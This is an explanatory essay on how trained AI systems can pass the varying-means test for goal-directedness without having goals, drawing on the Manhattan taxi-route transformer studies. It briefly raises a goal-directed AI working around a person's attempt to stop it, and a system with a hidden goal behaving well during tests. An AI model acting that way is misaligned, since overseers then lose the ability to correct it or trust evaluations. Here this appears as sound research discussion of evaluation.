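# False positives for goal-directedness in trained AI systems

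## The test of fixed ends by varying means and how a trained system can pass it without a goal

People treat something as goal-directed when they explain what it does by the outcome it is after. A falcon turns because its prey has turned, and a heat-seeking missile follows its target in much the same way. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what, if anything, the two have in common. The question has practical importance for artificial intelligence because an AI system with a goal may keep working towards it in situations that nobody tested, and may work around a person's attempt to stop it as it would any other obstacle.

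An old way to test whether a system has a goal is to block the route it usually takes and see whether it reaches the same end by another. This is the *varying-means test*, and the change of route after the block is a *reroute*. Trained AI systems often pass, but they can do so for reasons that have little to do with a goal. Such a pass is a *false positive*.

### James's test

The American psychologist William James gave the test its best-known form in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never pass round its sides. Romeo moves towards Juliet in just as straight a line when nothing is in the way, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it. His end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely", whereas the filings have only one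 path, and chance determines whether it leads to the magnet. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog rising through water. Under an inverted jar, the bubbles stay lodged against the glass, while the frog explores, goes back down and comes out round the rim.

James then concluded that if new conditions change the activity but not the result, "the idea of the yet unrealized end" must be helping to determine the activity. In other words, something in the system represents the end and selects the means. This is an inference to the best explanation, because it would be a strange coincidence if a mechanism that took no account of Juliet kept producing the movements needed to get past each new wall and reach her.

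Coincidence is not the only rival explanation, and physiologists had argued over the others for decades. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes experiments that the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published in 1853. Pflüger touched the thigh of a decapitated frog with acid, and the frog wiped the acid off with one foot. When he cut off that foot and applied the acid again, the frog typically used its other foot or rubbed the thigh against a nearby surface. In James's summary, Pflüger and his English ally G. H. Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would have swung the stump through the air (which some frogs did). They compared this to a shotgun, whose right trigger does not fire the left barrel.

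A gunsmith could build a gun with a second response for when the first fails. Any system with such a backup will pass the test, even if nothing in it represents the goal.

Later philosophers tried to describe the behaviour without assuming a cause. Tugby (2024), *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a system as *plastic* towards an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths. A system is *persistent* if it makes compensating changes when a disturbance would otherwise have kept it from the outcome. Persistence therefore describes behaviour and leaves open whether a goal explains it.

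### Models, context windows and scaffolds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the network examples or lets it act in a simulated environment, scores its outputs, and adjusts the weights to make better outputs more likely. Developers usually freeze the weights afterwards. The *model* is the frozen network on its own. A system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, whether a network learned the rule or a programmer wrote it. The *training distribution* is the set of situations and behaviour included in training, and its *coverage* is how much of the space of possible situations it includes.

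A language model is a network that first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of human writing. Developers then usually train it further on good answers and on tasks with a reward for success. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) note in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the model outputs a probability distribution over next tokens at each step, and that separate software samples from it. That software adds the sampled token to the text and runs the model again. The model's *context window* is the text it can read at one step, including its instructions and the record of its earlier actions. Since the weights stay fixed, anything that carries over from one step to the next must be in that text or in some store outside the model.

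To act on anything, a model needs a *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness. This program puts instructions into the context window, reads certain outputs as commands, carries them out and pastes the results back in. It may also keep notes and restart the model after a failure.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, built a small example of this. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text with one token per cell, and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. An ordinary program carried out the moves and left the agent in place if it tried to enter a wall. The main experiments stopped every run after one and a half times the length of the shortest path, to filter out runs in which the agent shuttled back and forth. How long the agent persisted therefore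 depended partly on this cut-off.

### Which system passed?

A pass on the varying-means test is a false positive if the system lacks the persistent goal that observers take the pass to show. Whether a pass meets this definition depends on which system is being tested. Suppose a model writes code that fails its tests, and the scaffold discards the attempt and resends the same instructions until an attempt passes. The eventual success is a false positive for the model, which starts fresh on each request and retains no goal between attempts. If the system being tested includes the scaffold, the same success is a true positive, because the loop checks whether the code passes and retries until it does.

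In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a formal definition and similarly find that agency depends on what is counted as the system. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep switching on the heater in the cold even if the heater had been rewired to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The paper treats reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) the same way, so the frozen policy is generally not an agent, while the training process as a whole is.

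A language model complicates that verdict because adding a description of the rewired heater to its context window can change its response without changing its weights. Whether a prompt or a notebook then counts as part of the agent depends on the case.

### Why the inference is weaker for trained systems

James could assume that Romeo had not practiced getting past the wall. This assumption often fails for a trained network, because the obstacle may have appeared in its training.

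The philosopher Rudolph Lotze raised this objection against Pflüger almost at once, suggesting that the frog's nervous system had perhaps learned its detours before it lost the brain. Klein describes an experiment that answered him. The experimenter laid the frog on its back, held one leg straight up and put acid on it. The frog raised its other leg to the same position and wiped. Few frogs can have been in that position before. This is a good reply but not a complete one, because a general habit of bringing a foot to wherever the skin stings might cover the new posture too. Networks raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since an obstacle that looks new to the experimenter may lie well inside the training distribution. Unlike the frog's past experience, though, the training data sometimes still exist and can be checked.

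A better-controlled case comes from rats. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* describes how D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, trained rats to swim through a maze for food and then added a raised floor so that they had to wade. After a single run they did as well as before. Macfarlane knew that the rats had practised swimming in that maze, not wading, so a memorised chain of strokes cannot explain the result. The experiment is less informative about what the rats were seeking, because testing that would have required moving the food.

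Training data may also record the behaviour of beings that had goals. In *imitation learning*, a network learns to reproduce a demonstrator's actions, and a language model learns from text in which people find ways round locked doors and broken software. An actor playing Romeo climbs the wall because the character loves Juliet, whether or not the actor does. A language model can likewise generate the words and actions of a *persona*, a character whose pursuit of an end shapes the text for as long as the character is in play. The system does change its route when it meets an obstacle, but the end that explains the change may belong to the demonstrator or the character.

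The result of the test also depends on which parts of the system are present. In his early papers Lewes reported what "decapitated" frogs could do without specifying which brain structures he had destroyed. Experimenters came to agree once they were precise about where they had cut. T. H. Huxley wrote in 1870 that a frog without its cerebral hemispheres could still jump and swim, but did neither spontaneously. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that even a frog without its medulla, the lowest part of the brain stem, would switch feet to wipe off acid, although it could no longer turn itself over or breathe on its own. An AI agent also has parts, namely a model, sampling procedure, prompt, tools, memory and retry rules. A report that "the agent found another way" is about as imprecise as Lewes's early papers, because it doesn't identify which of these parts were responsible.

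### Changing the end and changing the obstacle

Two interventions largely distinguish these explanations. One is to change the end that the system represents and see whether its choice of means changes accordingly, and the other is to change the obstacle and see whether the end stays the same.

An example from Kenton and colleagues shows why both are needed. A mouse stands on the middle one of three squares, on ice. It lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

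0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Now move the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and let the mouse learn of the change. The odds swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will switch to the left. Alternatively, leave the cheese alone and make the ice so bad that three times in four the mouse slides the wrong way. The odds swap again, and now a mouse that is after cheese goes left in order to arrive on the right. A mouse with a mere habit of going right does neither.

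The test needs the proviso that the mouse learns of the change, because a system that cannot detect that the cheese has moved will fail whatever its goals are.

Arghal and colleagues ran versions of both interventions. When they swapped the agent's starting square with the goal square, they found no statistically significant difference in performance, so the agent's moves did depend on where the goal was. In another set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key to get past a locked door. It succeeded in every run, which looks like choosing a means to an end. They then removed the door but left the key. The agent no longer picked up the key in most runs, but it still did so in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This suggests that some of the key-fetching in the locked grids came from a tendency to move towards keys whether or not they were needed.

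No list of interventions can identify a goal completely. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. An experiment can separate two of these descriptions only if they predict different responses to a change the experimenter makes. For most practical purposes, it is enough to know whether an AI system will keep going when its path is blocked, and roughly what it is heading towards.

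### Behaviour or inner structure

Researchers disagree about whether passing enough such tests would *amount* to having a goal, or would only be evidence of one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance belongs to the behavioural side. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that attributing them helps to predict what it does. A measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, takes a similar approach. It scores how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system optimises a given utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The best argument for this side is that people ask whether an AI system has a goal because they want to know what it will do. If two systems would act identically in every possible situation, they are equally safe or equally dangerous, and a difference in wiring that could never affect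 their actions is a poor reason to credit only one of them with a goal.

That argument depends heavily on the phrase "every possible situation". Tugby discusses an old example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat could be waiting for a mouse or for a bird, and the crouch fits both. To decide between them by behaviour, we have to appeal to what the cat *would* do if a mouse came out. Tugby argues that the most obvious ways to turn such conditionals into a definition either face counterexamples or become vacuous.

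People who require an inner structure build on the same gap. Nobody observes a system in every situation, and many mechanisms fit any finite record of its behaviour but would behave differently in the situations one wants to predict. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, searches through possible continuations with the help of networks that evaluate positions. The evaluating network plays well even without the search. An onlooker could hardly tell from a few moves whether the program was using search, but knowing this helps to predict its play in unfamiliar positions. Arghal and colleagues add two worries about behavioural tests. A system may have a goal but consistently fail because it lacks the ability to achieve it, and a system with a hidden goal may behave well in a test because good behaviour serves that goal. I find the case for requiring an inner structure the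 stronger one for AI systems, because a finite record is all anybody has.

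## The test of fixed ends by varying means and how a trained system can pass it without a goal

People call something goal-directed when they explain its behavior by the outcome it is pursuing. A falcon turns because its prey has turned, and a heat-seeking missile follows its target in much the same way. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what, if anything, the two have in common. The question has practical importance for AI because a system with a goal may keep pursuing it in situations that nobody tested, and may work around a person's attempt to stop it as it would any other obstacle.

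An old way to test whether a system has a goal is to block the route it usually takes and see whether it reaches the same end by another. We call this the *varying-means test*, and we call the change of route after the block a *reroute*. Trained AI systems often pass this test, but they can pass for reasons that have little to do with a goal, and we call such a pass a *false positive*.

### James's test

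The American psychologist William James gave the test its best-known form in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never pass round the sides. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet if nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog rising through water. Under an inverted jar, the bubbles stay lodged against the glass, while the frog explores, goes back down and comes out round the rim. Romeo's end is fixed but "the path may be modified indefinitely", whereas the filings have only one path and reach the magnet only if it happens to lead there.

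James inferred that if new conditions change the activity but not the result, "the idea of the yet unrealized end" must be helping to determine the activity. That is, something in the system stands for the end and selects the means. This is an inference to the best explanation, since it would be a strange coincidence if a mechanism that took no account of Juliet kept producing, for each new wall, the movements that lead to her.

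Physiologists had argued for decades over rival explanations other than coincidence. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes an experiment that the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published in 1853. Pflüger touched the thigh of a decapitated frog with acid, and the frog wiped it off with one foot. He then cut off that foot and applied the acid again. Typically the frog used its other foot or rubbed the thigh against a nearby surface. Pflüger and his English ally G. H. Lewes argued, in James's summary, that a mere mechanism would have swung the stump through the air (as some frogs did) and could no more have switched to another movement than a shotgun's right trigger could fire the left barrel.

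A gunsmith could build a gun with a second response that takes over when the first one fails. Any system with such a backup will pass the test, even if nothing in it represents a goal.

Later philosophers tried to describe the behaviour without assuming a cause. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) calls a system *plastic* towards an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths. It calls a system *persistent* if it makes compensating changes when a disturbance would otherwise have kept it from the outcome. Calling a system persistent therefore describes its behaviour without specifying whether a goal explains it.

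### Models, context windows and scaffolds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the network examples or lets it act in a simulated environment, scores its outputs, and adjusts the weights to make better outputs more likely. Developers usually freeze the weights afterwards, and the frozen network on its own is the *model*. A system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, whether a network learned the rule or a programmer wrote it. The *training distribution* consists of the situations and behaviour included in training, and *coverage* is how much of the range of possible situations it includes.

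A language model is a network first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of human writing. Developers then usually train it further on good answers and on tasks with a reward for success. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) notes that the model outputs a probability distribution over next tokens at each step, and that separate machinery samples from it. That machinery adds the sampled token to the text and runs the model again. The text the model can read at one step is its *context window*, which holds its instructions and the record of its earlier actions. Since the weights stay fixed, anything that carries over from one step to the next has to be in that text or in a store outside the model.

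A model needs a *scaffold*, also called a harness, to act on anything. This program puts instructions into the context window, reads certain outputs as commands, carries them out and pastes the results back in. It may also keep notes and restart the model after a failure.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a small case of this. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text with one token per cell, and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. An ordinary program carried out the moves and left the agent in place if it tried to enter a wall. The main experiments capped each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest path, which filtered out runs in which the agent shuttled back and forth. The cap therefore partly determined how long the agent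 persisted.

### Which system passed?

A pass on the varying-means test is a false positive if the system lacks the persistent goal that observers infer from the pass, so the verdict depends on which system is being judged. Suppose a model writes code that fails its tests, and a scaffold discards each failed attempt and prompts the model again with the same instructions until an attempt passes. The eventual success is a false positive for the model, which starts fresh on each request and retains no goal between attempts. It is a true positive for the model and scaffold together, because the loop checks whether the code passes and repeats until it does.

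*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also makes agency relative, starting from a formal definition. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is one. Similarly, in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the frozen policy generally does not qualify as an agent, but the training process as a whole does.

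A language model complicates that verdict, because it can read about the rewired heater in its context window and respond differently without any change to its weights. The boundary of the agent then depends on the case, and may include a prompt or a notebook.

### Why the inference is weaker for trained systems

James could assume that Romeo had not practiced getting past the wall. That assumption often fails for a trained network, because the obstacle may have appeared in its training.

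The philosopher Rudolph Lotze soon raised this objection against Pflüger, suggesting that the frog's nervous system might have learned its detours before it lost the brain. Klein describes an experiment that served as a reply. The experimenter laid the frog on its back, held one leg straight up and put acid on it. The frog raised its other leg to the same position and wiped. Few frogs would have been in that position before, so the experiment is good evidence against Lotze's objection. It doesn't fully answer him, because a general habit of bringing a foot to wherever the skin stings might cover new postures as well as familiar ones. Networks raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since an obstacle that looks new to the experimenter may lie well inside the training distribution. Unlike the frog's past experience, though, a network's training data can sometimes still be checked.

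An experiment with rats provides a better-controlled case. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* describes how D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, trained rats to swim through a maze for food and then put in a raised floor, so that they had to wade. After a single run they did as well as before. Macfarlane knew that the rats had practised only swimming in that maze, so a memorised chain of strokes cannot explain the result. The experiment is less informative about what the rats were after, because he would have had to move the food to test that.

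Training data may also record the behaviour of beings that had goals. In *imitation learning* a network learns to reproduce a demonstrator's actions, and a language model learns from text in which people find ways round locked doors and broken software. An actor playing Romeo climbs the wall because Romeo loves Juliet, whether or not the actor does. A language model can likewise generate the words and actions of a *persona*, a character whose pursuit of an end shapes the text for as long as the model is producing that character. The system then does find another route round an obstacle, but the end that explains it may belong to the demonstrator or the character.

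Lewes's early papers reported what "decapitated" frogs could do, but didn't specify which brain structures he had destroyed. Experimenters came to agree once they specified where they had cut. T. H. Huxley wrote in 1870 that a frog without its cerebral hemispheres could still jump and swim, but did neither spontaneously. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that even a frog without its medulla, the lowest part of the brain stem, would switch feet to wipe off acid, although it could no longer turn itself over or breathe on its own. An AI agent also has several parts: a model, sampling procedure, prompt, tools, memory and retry rules. Like Lewes's early papers, a report that "the agent found another way" doesn't specify which parts were involved.

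### Changing the end and changing the obstacle

Researchers can mostly distinguish these explanations with two interventions. They can change the end that the system represents and see whether its choice of means changes to match, and they can change the obstacle and see whether the end stays the same.

An example from Kenton and colleagues makes this concrete. A mouse stands on the middle one of three squares, on ice. It lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

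0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Now move the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and let the mouse learn of the change. The odds swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will switch to the left. Alternatively, leave the cheese alone and make the ice so bad that three times in four the mouse slides the wrong way. The odds swap again, and now a mouse that is after cheese goes left in order to arrive on the right. A mouse with a mere habit of going right keeps going right in both cases.

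The test requires that the mouse learn the cheese has moved, because a system that cannot detect the move will fail whatever its goals are.

Arghal and colleagues ran versions of both interventions. When they swapped the agent's starting square with the goal square, they found no statistically significant difference in performance, so the agent's moves did depend on where the goal was. In another set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded in every run, which looks like choosing a means for an end. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The agent therefore left the key alone in most runs where it wasn't needed, but the other runs suggest that some of its behaviour in the locked grids came from an attraction to keys regardless of their use.

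No list of interventions can identify a system's goal exactly. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse in a maze is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. An experiment can distinguish two of these descriptions only if they predict different responses to a change the experimenter makes. For most practical purposes, it is enough to know whether an AI system will keep going when it is blocked, and roughly what it is pursuing.

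### Behaviour or inner structure

Researchers disagree about whether passing enough such tests would *amount* to having a goal, or would only be evidence of one.

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which belongs to the behavioural side, a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that attributing them helps to predict what it does. Similarly, a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, scores how well one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it optimises a given utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The best argument for this side is that people ask whether an AI system has a goal because they want to know what it will do. If two systems would act identically in every possible situation, they are equally safe or equally dangerous, and an internal difference that could never affect their actions is a poor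 reason to credit only one of them with a goal.

That argument depends heavily on the phrase "every possible situation". Tugby discusses an old example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat could be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. To tell which from behaviour, we have to appeal to what the cat *would* do if a mouse came out, and Tugby argues that the most obvious ways to turn such conditionals into a definition either face counterexamples or become vacuous.

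People who require an inner structure start from the same gap. Nobody observes a system in every situation, and the many mechanisms that fit a finite record can behave differently in the situations we want to predict. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat top human players, searches through possible continuations with the help of networks that evaluate positions, but the evaluating network also plays well without the search. An onlooker could hardly tell the two players apart from a few moves, yet knowing which one is playing helps to predict its moves in unfamiliar positions. Arghal and colleagues add two worries about behavioural tests. A system may have a goal but consistently fail because it lacks the ability to achieve it, and a system with a hidden goal may behave well in a test because good behaviour serves that goal. For AI systems, the argument for requiring an inner structure seems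 the stronger one, because we only ever have a finite record of their behaviour.

Attempts to find this structure inside trained networks have had mixed results. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be recognised from a system's internals, since very different mechanisms can realise the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned did no better than chance, though this result covers only the weights of very simple networks. Arghal and colleagues instead studied a language model's internal activity while it navigated a grid. Their probes (small networks trained to read that activity) recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of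 agent and goal, as well as plans several moves long.

Still, finding the goal square's position inside the model with a probe doesn't show that the model has a goal. The model had just read the grid, and might represent the position without using it to choose moves. To find out, somebody would have to change the represented position and see whether the model moves toward the new one.

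## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes and forced detours

Researchers have made edits of this kind in a network that produces taxi directions for Manhattan. The case is unusually clear because the street map is known exactly and the network learned only from routes, so any ability it has to find another way must come from those routes.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network trained only on turn-by-turn directions learns a map of the city. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where each street leads from one intersection to the next and is labelled with one of eight compass directions. The median intersection has two exits. Each route is a line of text that starts with the origin and destination, continues with one direction per move and finishes with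 a stop token. The researchers trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next token in these lines. They then gave a trained network an origin and a destination and had it generate the rest of the route, so the goal it worked towards came from its prompt.

The researchers built three training sets. For the *shortest paths*, they took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides in 2014 and computed the shortest route between them, which gave 2.9 million routes. For the *noisy shortest paths*, they lengthened every street by a random amount to imitate traffic and recomputed the shortest routes. Repeating this with 50 different sets of delays gave 31 million routes. For the *random walks*, they picked a starting intersection and a length between 3 and 100 moves, then took a random exit at every intersection. These walks weren't aimed at a destination,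 but the text listed the final intersection as the "destination" anyway. This set has 91 million routes.

On ordinary trips between pairs of locations that were not the endpoints of any training route, all three networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the true shortest ones.

### The detour test

The detour test changes a route while the network is writing it. At each step the network outputs its most probable next move, and with a set probability a program replaces that move with another legal one. The random version picks any legal move, and the adversarial version picks the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The network then continues from the altered text, which contains everything needed to work out the taxi's current location. Detours must leave the destination reachable within the 100-move limit. A route passes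 if every move follows a real street and the route ends at the destination.

Vafa and colleagues found the following shares of valid routes under random detours:

| Training data | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Adversarial detours made little difference to the first two networks but affected the random-walk network more. It still completed 93% of routes when the program replaced half of its moves, but only 51% when the program replaced three quarters.

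The 1% column is the most informative for the shortest-path network. The network's training routes average about 38 moves, so at that rate about 32% of routes would get at least one override (1 − 0.99^38 ≈ 0.32). The share of valid routes fell by 30 points. Even allowing for a sampling error of about five points, a single override must have made most of the affected routes invalid.

The test moves the taxi and leaves the map unchanged, although MIT's news account, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), describes the researchers as having closed some streets. A real closure would be a different problem for these networks, since any information they have about the streets is in their frozen weights and the vocabulary of origins, destinations and directions cannot express that a street is closed. So the test measures whether a network compensates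 after someone displaces the taxi, but not how it would respond to a blocked street.

### Two routes to one corner

Vafa and colleagues blamed the failures on the networks' maps. Their main evidence came from a measure they call *sequence compression*. Suppose two taxis bound for the same pier reach the same corner, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. Any continuation that is acceptable for one should be acceptable for the other. A network that merely continued familiar-looking strings of directions wouldn't necessarily treat the two alike.

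To compute the measure, the researchers picked a corner and a destination at random and drew two different routes of equal length to that corner. They had the network write 30 continuations after the first route, using only tokens to which it gave a probability above 1%. Then they put the same continuations after the second route. The pair failed if the network now gave any of their tokens a probability of 1% or below. The shortest-path network passed on 10% of pairs, the noisy one on 5% and the random-walk one on 50%.

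A companion measure checks whether a network treats different situations differently, and the random-walk network scored almost perfectly on it. The network seemed to distinguish between any two corners, but to fail half the time to recognize that two routes had led to the same corner.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct a street map from each network's routes, adding a new street whenever a route used one that didn't exist. The random-walk network's map had streets pointing in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other roads. To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, they randomly corrupted correct routes at the same error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map of New York.

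The compression measure is strict, though. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 tokens, and one improbable token among them fails the pair. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token, the random-walk network scored 100%. A score of 50% on full continuations could mean that the network often fails to recognise the corner, or that it recognises the corner but makes a mistake later in the route, and behaviour alone could hardly distinguish the two.

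### A map and a compass inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the large random-walk network. At each step, the network passes a list of 1,600 numbers through 48 layers, each of which modifies the list. The researchers averaged this list over many visits to one intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. They used the result, a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space, as that intersection's *position feature*. They could then identify the taxi's location on a new ride by finding the feature that best matched the current list. At the eighteenth layer, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

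The researchers also looked for a representation of the streets in the network. For each of the eight directions, they trained a probe to predict from the network's activity which intersection the taxi would reach if it moved that way. The probes were right for 89% of legal moves at intersections they had not been trained on.

The network might not use the map that can be read from its activity, so the researchers tested this by editing the map. Suppose the taxi is at a corner just west of its destination and should go east. Another corner lies just south of the destination, and a taxi there should go north. The researchers subtracted the first corner's feature from the network's activity and added the second's, an edit they call *teleportation*. If the network uses the map to choose moves, it should now output "north", even though the directions in the text still lead to the western corner.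 In 200 such scenes, the edited network output the move that was correct for the second corner 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the features of random intersections.

Knowing where the taxi is does not determine which way it should go. For that, the network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a representation of the straight-line direction from the taxi to its destination. They found it by sorting moments from many rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination, after subtracting each intersection's own average so that location dropped out. Let θ_b be the bearing of group b and μ_b the average activity in that group. Two weighted sums then define the compass:

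v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b.

If the network did not encode the bearing, the 16 averages would be nearly the same and both sums would be close to zero. For a new moment with activity h, the dot products h·v_cos and h·v_sin are the horizontal and vertical components of a vector whose angle is the estimated bearing. The median error on new rides was 18°, compared with 90° for random guessing.

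To test what the compass does, the researchers overwrote it with a chosen bearing at each of up to 12 legal moves, while the prompt still named the original destination. The taxi travelled in the imposed direction, again with a median error of about 18°. This is similar to moving the cheese, except that the researchers changed only the network's representation of where the goal is.

They also removed the compass to measure what it contributed, a test called an *ablation*. Arrivals fell from 94% to 23% on trips of 18 to 32 moves, and from 100% to 68% on trips of 3 to 6 moves. At least 99.5% of moves were still legal, and removing a random component of the same size changed almost nothing. The network therefore has two mechanisms. The position feature raises the probability of moves that exist at the present corner, and the compass picks out those that lead towards the destination.

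The network was trained entirely on random walks, and its own routes also wander, averaging 3.7 times the shortest possible length. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in its activity that controls how much the routes wander. When they pushed the activity one way along this direction, the routes that arrived averaged only 1.26 times the shortest length, while arrivals dropped from 95% to 89%. So the network can travel fairly straight to a destination, though it normally doesn't.

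### How overlapping positions produce illegal moves

Beckmann and colleagues trace many of the transformer's bad routes to how it stores positions. The features of more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they have to overlap, and activity that represents one intersection also partly activates the features of others. Normally the correct intersection's signal is strong enough that this doesn't matter. But the signal weakens when the destination is far away or the route so far is unlikely, and background noise grows with the number of moves, so a wrong intersection's feature can eventually become the strongest.

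If the taxi is at a corner with exits north and east, but the strongest feature belongs to a corner with exits north and west, the network may output "west" even though no street runs that way. Less severe interference can also cause an illegal move, since wrong features sometimes add probability to one even when the correct feature is still the strongest.

Most of these mix-ups do no harm. Intersections with the same exits tend to have similar features, so the network usually confuses an intersection with one where the same moves are legal. It can also recover, because it keeps using the positions it computed at earlier steps. When the researchers erased that information on rides of about 30 moves, accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 15%.

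The hardest form of the detour test replaced moves adversarially with probability 75%. Over 10,000 rides, the network reached its destination 64% of the time, made an illegal move 26% of the time and stopped in the wrong place 11% of the time. A single forced move disturbed the position signal no more than a move the network had chosen. The damage came from the accumulation of forced moves, which often left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, a situation that hardly ever occurs in the training data. States with at least 40 moves behind and 20 still to go made up 32% of the detour rides, but only 0.4% of ordinary held-out rides.

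The compression result has a similar explanation. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair, including the 94 that failed, the network's activity represented the correct shared corner for both routes. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. When the destination was one to four moves away, 98% of pairs passed, and when it was more than 60 moves away, 17% did. For this network, then, the measure mostly reflects how likely a long remaining ride is to go wrong. The measure can also overrate a network, because two routes can agree on the same wrong continuation. Very early in training, a different random-walk network scored 40% on compression when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

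As a last check, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position feature to the network's activity after every move. Arrivals in the detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and compression from 52% to 69%. That supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either this repair is incomplete or something else contributes. Some of the remaining failures may come from stopping in the wrong place. Late in long rides that are still far from the destination, another feature becomes active and raises the probability of the stop token. No training route went beyond 100 moves, and the taxi's persistence also tends to end around that length.

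### A network can have a compass and still fail

The same tools give a surprising result for the networks that failed the detour test. The table shows Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, with the adversarial test at 75% in the last column.

| Training data | Error when steering the compass | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Intersections with the exact set of legal moves | Arrivals under detours |
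|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 26° | 13% | 18% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 23° | 17% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 18° | 99.6% | 99% | 63% |

The shortest-path networks also have a working goal compass. When the researchers set it to a bearing and allowed only legal moves, the taxi went in roughly that direction. Yet these networks almost never reach the destination under detours. They don't reliably track where the taxi is or which moves are possible there.

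This is the false negative that Arghal and colleagues worried about, in which a system represents an end but has too little ability to reach it. The destination in the prompt determines a direction inside the shortest-path network, and that direction influences every move. The network fails because this influence is useless when the move it favours does not exist. Somebody who saw its valid routes fall from 99% to 8% might reasonably conclude instead that it had memorised sequences of moves and made little use of the destination.

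Despite the 13%, the shortest-path network does contain information about the taxi's location in some form. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe that recovered the current intersection 91% of the time on ordinary routes. Editing that information works much less well. Teleportation succeeded in 27% of scenes for this network, compared with more than 80% for networks trained on random walks.

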